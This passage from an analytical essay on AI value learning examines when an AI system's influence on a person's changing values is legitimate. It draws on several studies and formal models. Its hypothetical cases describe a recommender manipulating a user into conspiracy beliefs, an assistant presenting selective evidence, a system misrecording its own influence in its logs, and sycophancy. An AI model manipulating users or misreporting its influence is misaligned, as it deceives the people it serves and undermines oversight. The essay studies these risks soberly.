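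The argument needs only one pair of cases with the same structure and different right actions. One could say that Diana's case doesn't provide this because the trainer should leave her alone when she doesn't want a nudge, and Carroll and colleagues agree that nudging her might be paternalistic. But Mara's case can supply the pair. At 4, she doesn't want to hear about fish over dinner. At 7, she is glad that her assistant brought it up. Her scores could be exactly the same whether the assistant had informed her by showing her all ten findings on fish and pain or misled her by showing her only the six that support one side.

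A better objection is that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on this omission, but they doubt that a designer could ever include everything relevant. The objection seems right in principle, so the designer should look for information beyond the scores. More sophisticated mathematics won't replace that information. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has chosen an objective, they can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary one with a fixed scoring rule by treating the whole history as part of the current state, but this doesn't help them choose the objective.

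### The same ambiguity in real choices

*Moral Change or Noise?* found a similar problem in data from 404 people, who chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They made 60 choices per session and completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. When the same case came up again, they changed their answers about 6–20% of the time on average.

The researchers sorted participants by how steady their answers were and how steady the decision rules inferred from those answers were. Two of the groups, 196 people in total, tended to rely on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. Their choices fit two explanations. They may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, in which case a value learner should trust their earlier answers. Or they may have worked out which features mattered to them, in which case it should trust the later ones.

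Another 153 people gave unsteady answers and also changed how much weight they put on each feature. They might have been careless, undecided, or judging each case on its own merits. The researchers trained a separate model on each person's choices, and the average error rate was 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the steadiest one. The unsteady group's models also tended to become less accurate as more time passed after training. These results show that instability makes people harder to predict, but not which of their answers a model should predict.

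The study doesn't cover slow changes over months or years, and its participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions. But even though they answered the same kind of question repeatedly under fairly controlled conditions, their choices didn't show why they had changed. The researchers call this a fundamental limitation of learning from choices and recommend collecting people's reasons too.

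### Information that could break the tie

Knowing people's reasons for a change would often help. Diana might say that she sleeps better after a workout, which she and the trainer can check. Converted Bob might cite a secret document that turns out to be fake. But people can give reasons that had little to do with their choices. In the kidney study, participants who completed all five sessions also rated how much each feature mattered to them, and these ratings sometimes differed from what the researchers had inferred from their choices. The system can also supply the reasons. If every argument Bob knows came from the recommender, his fluent defense of his new beliefs is mostly evidence of what it showed him.

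The history of the change could settle the question more directly. It matters whether Diana hired the trainer and can switch it off, which is close to Ammann's criterion of self-determination. It also matters whether the recommender tested thousands of videos on Bob until one worked. The assistant would need a record of the campaign's influence on Mara, and it could log its own as well. But a system that benefits from a change shouldn't be the only one recording how it happened. The recommender could omit the rejected videos, or record Bob's click on "show me more" as a free choice when earlier videos had already made him want to click. An outside auditor could keep a separate copy, but would then have a detailed record of Mara's private life.

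A short record can also mislead. The rubric in *Who's in Charge?* counts a value as distorted only if the AI's influence in the conversation under review distorted it. This is sensible for grading one conversation because it avoids blaming a chatbot for what a user's friends or therapist did. But if the chatbot changed Bob's values last month and he cheerfully asks for more today, today's conversation may look fine.

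People can also say which kinds of influence they accept. Mara might allow the assistant to remind her of things she has said and to show her evidence from both sides, but forbid it to time its messages for when she feels guilty. These judgments are about how a change happens, and the model of Carroll and colleagues can represent them only indirectly. They suggest letting people score moves from one cognitive state to another, as well as the system's actions. Bob's and Diana's cases could then have different structures in the model, because Diana might approve of becoming energized through exercise while Bob disapproves of becoming a believer through a stream of videos.

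In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users. Many wanted to make their own decisions. Others wanted the AI to be unbiased, but they disagreed about what the bias was. Some objected to a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and others to a "woke/liberal" one, so a promise to be neutral would mean different things to each group.

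People's judgments about influence can change along with their other preferences. After his conversion, Bob may say that a stream of videos is an excellent way to learn. Asking people in advance avoids this problem but creates another. Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice, who has health problems, tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Her earlier instruction might be protecting her from temptation, or she might have recovered and no longer need it. The assistant would have to look again at her reasons and history to find out what had changed.

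These sources are most useful together, provided that the same influence hasn't shaped them all. The assistant has a good case for following Mara to 7 if her reasons hold up, an independent log shows that she saw both sides, and she had approved of that kind of discussion a year earlier. The sources' agreement is much weaker evidence if the assistant supplied her reasons, kept the only log and wrote the question about what influence she would accept.

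### Conditions on acceptable influence

Kanwal and Tran extend Carroll and colleagues' model by representing a person's beliefs separately from her preferences. Instead of choosing one self to satisfy, their system tries to improve the person's well-being as it estimates it, subject to limits on how it may change her. Besides their cap on changes in her preferences, they propose four conditions:

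- **Inner coherence.** The system must not create too much conflict between a person's short-term wants, her goals, her identity and her deeper values.
- **Reflective endorsement.** Looking back from the end, she must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The system must not increase factual error in the beliefs that shape her preferences.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

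Epistemic integrity distinguishes Bob's case from Diana's. Conspiracy videos will usually make Bob's beliefs less accurate, while a nudge to exercise needn't make Diana believe anything false. Epistemic integrity could also flag an assistant that showed Mara only six of the ten findings, if the measure of error compares her confidence with what all the evidence supports. Including it improves the model by adding a relevant difference that the original scores left out. But it works only if someone can say what the evidence supports. Kanwal and Tran also limit it to factual error, so it can't settle whether Derek should become a poet if he already knows what the life is like.

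The other conditions are less reliable. Reflective endorsement depends on the person's final preferences, so converted Bob could pass for the same reason that final reward favors converting him. A cult could produce inner coherence by removing every desire that conflicts with its doctrine. Empowerment would count against that cult if it left its members with few options, but a system confident in a wrong estimate of someone's values would have little reason to preserve their options.

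Kanwal and Tran haven't tested these conditions, and they leave open how to measure coherence or error and what levels of each are acceptable. They acknowledge that comparing a system against no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path involves addiction or violence. Designers using their framework still have to make such choices and must state them openly.

*HumanAgencyBench* tests only how an assistant behaves, so it doesn't depend on deciding which values are good. Its simulated users have odd values, such as a preference for palindromes, that conflict with ordinary benefits such as money. An assistant does well if it helps the user act on the odd value. This is a good test of whether an assistant respects a harmless preference it doesn't share. But an assistant could do well by always following the user's present values, and it would then also give converted Bob his videos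 and leave Diana on the couch.

Tomašev and colleagues, who build on Kanwal and Tran's ideas, also worked out how far an out-of-date assistant can hold its user back. In their simplest case, the values that would suit the user's circumstances drift at a steady speed *v*. The user learns from those circumstances at rate *w*, while the assistant, with its learning rate λ, pulls the user toward its own picture with strength α. In the long run, the user trails behind by

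$$\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda w}\,v$$

With their default settings of α = λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05, the gap is 40 steps' worth of drift, compared with 20 if the assistant had no influence. Raising λ to 0.5 cuts the gap to 24. In their simulations of sudden changes, recovery also took much longer when the assistant had a strong influence and updated slowly. Sycophancy made the problem worse in their analysis, because users who don't notice that an assistant is out of date keep relying on it.

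This supports updating quickly when a person's values are changing for the better, but it doesn't protect Bob. Tomašev and colleagues can call a lag harmful because their model specifies which values suit the circumstances at every step. They accept that resisting social change is sometimes a moral necessity, but their measure of success doesn't reflect this. If everyone around Mara stopped caring about how animals die, and her life became easier the more she agreed with them, her 7 would count as a failure to adapt under the model.
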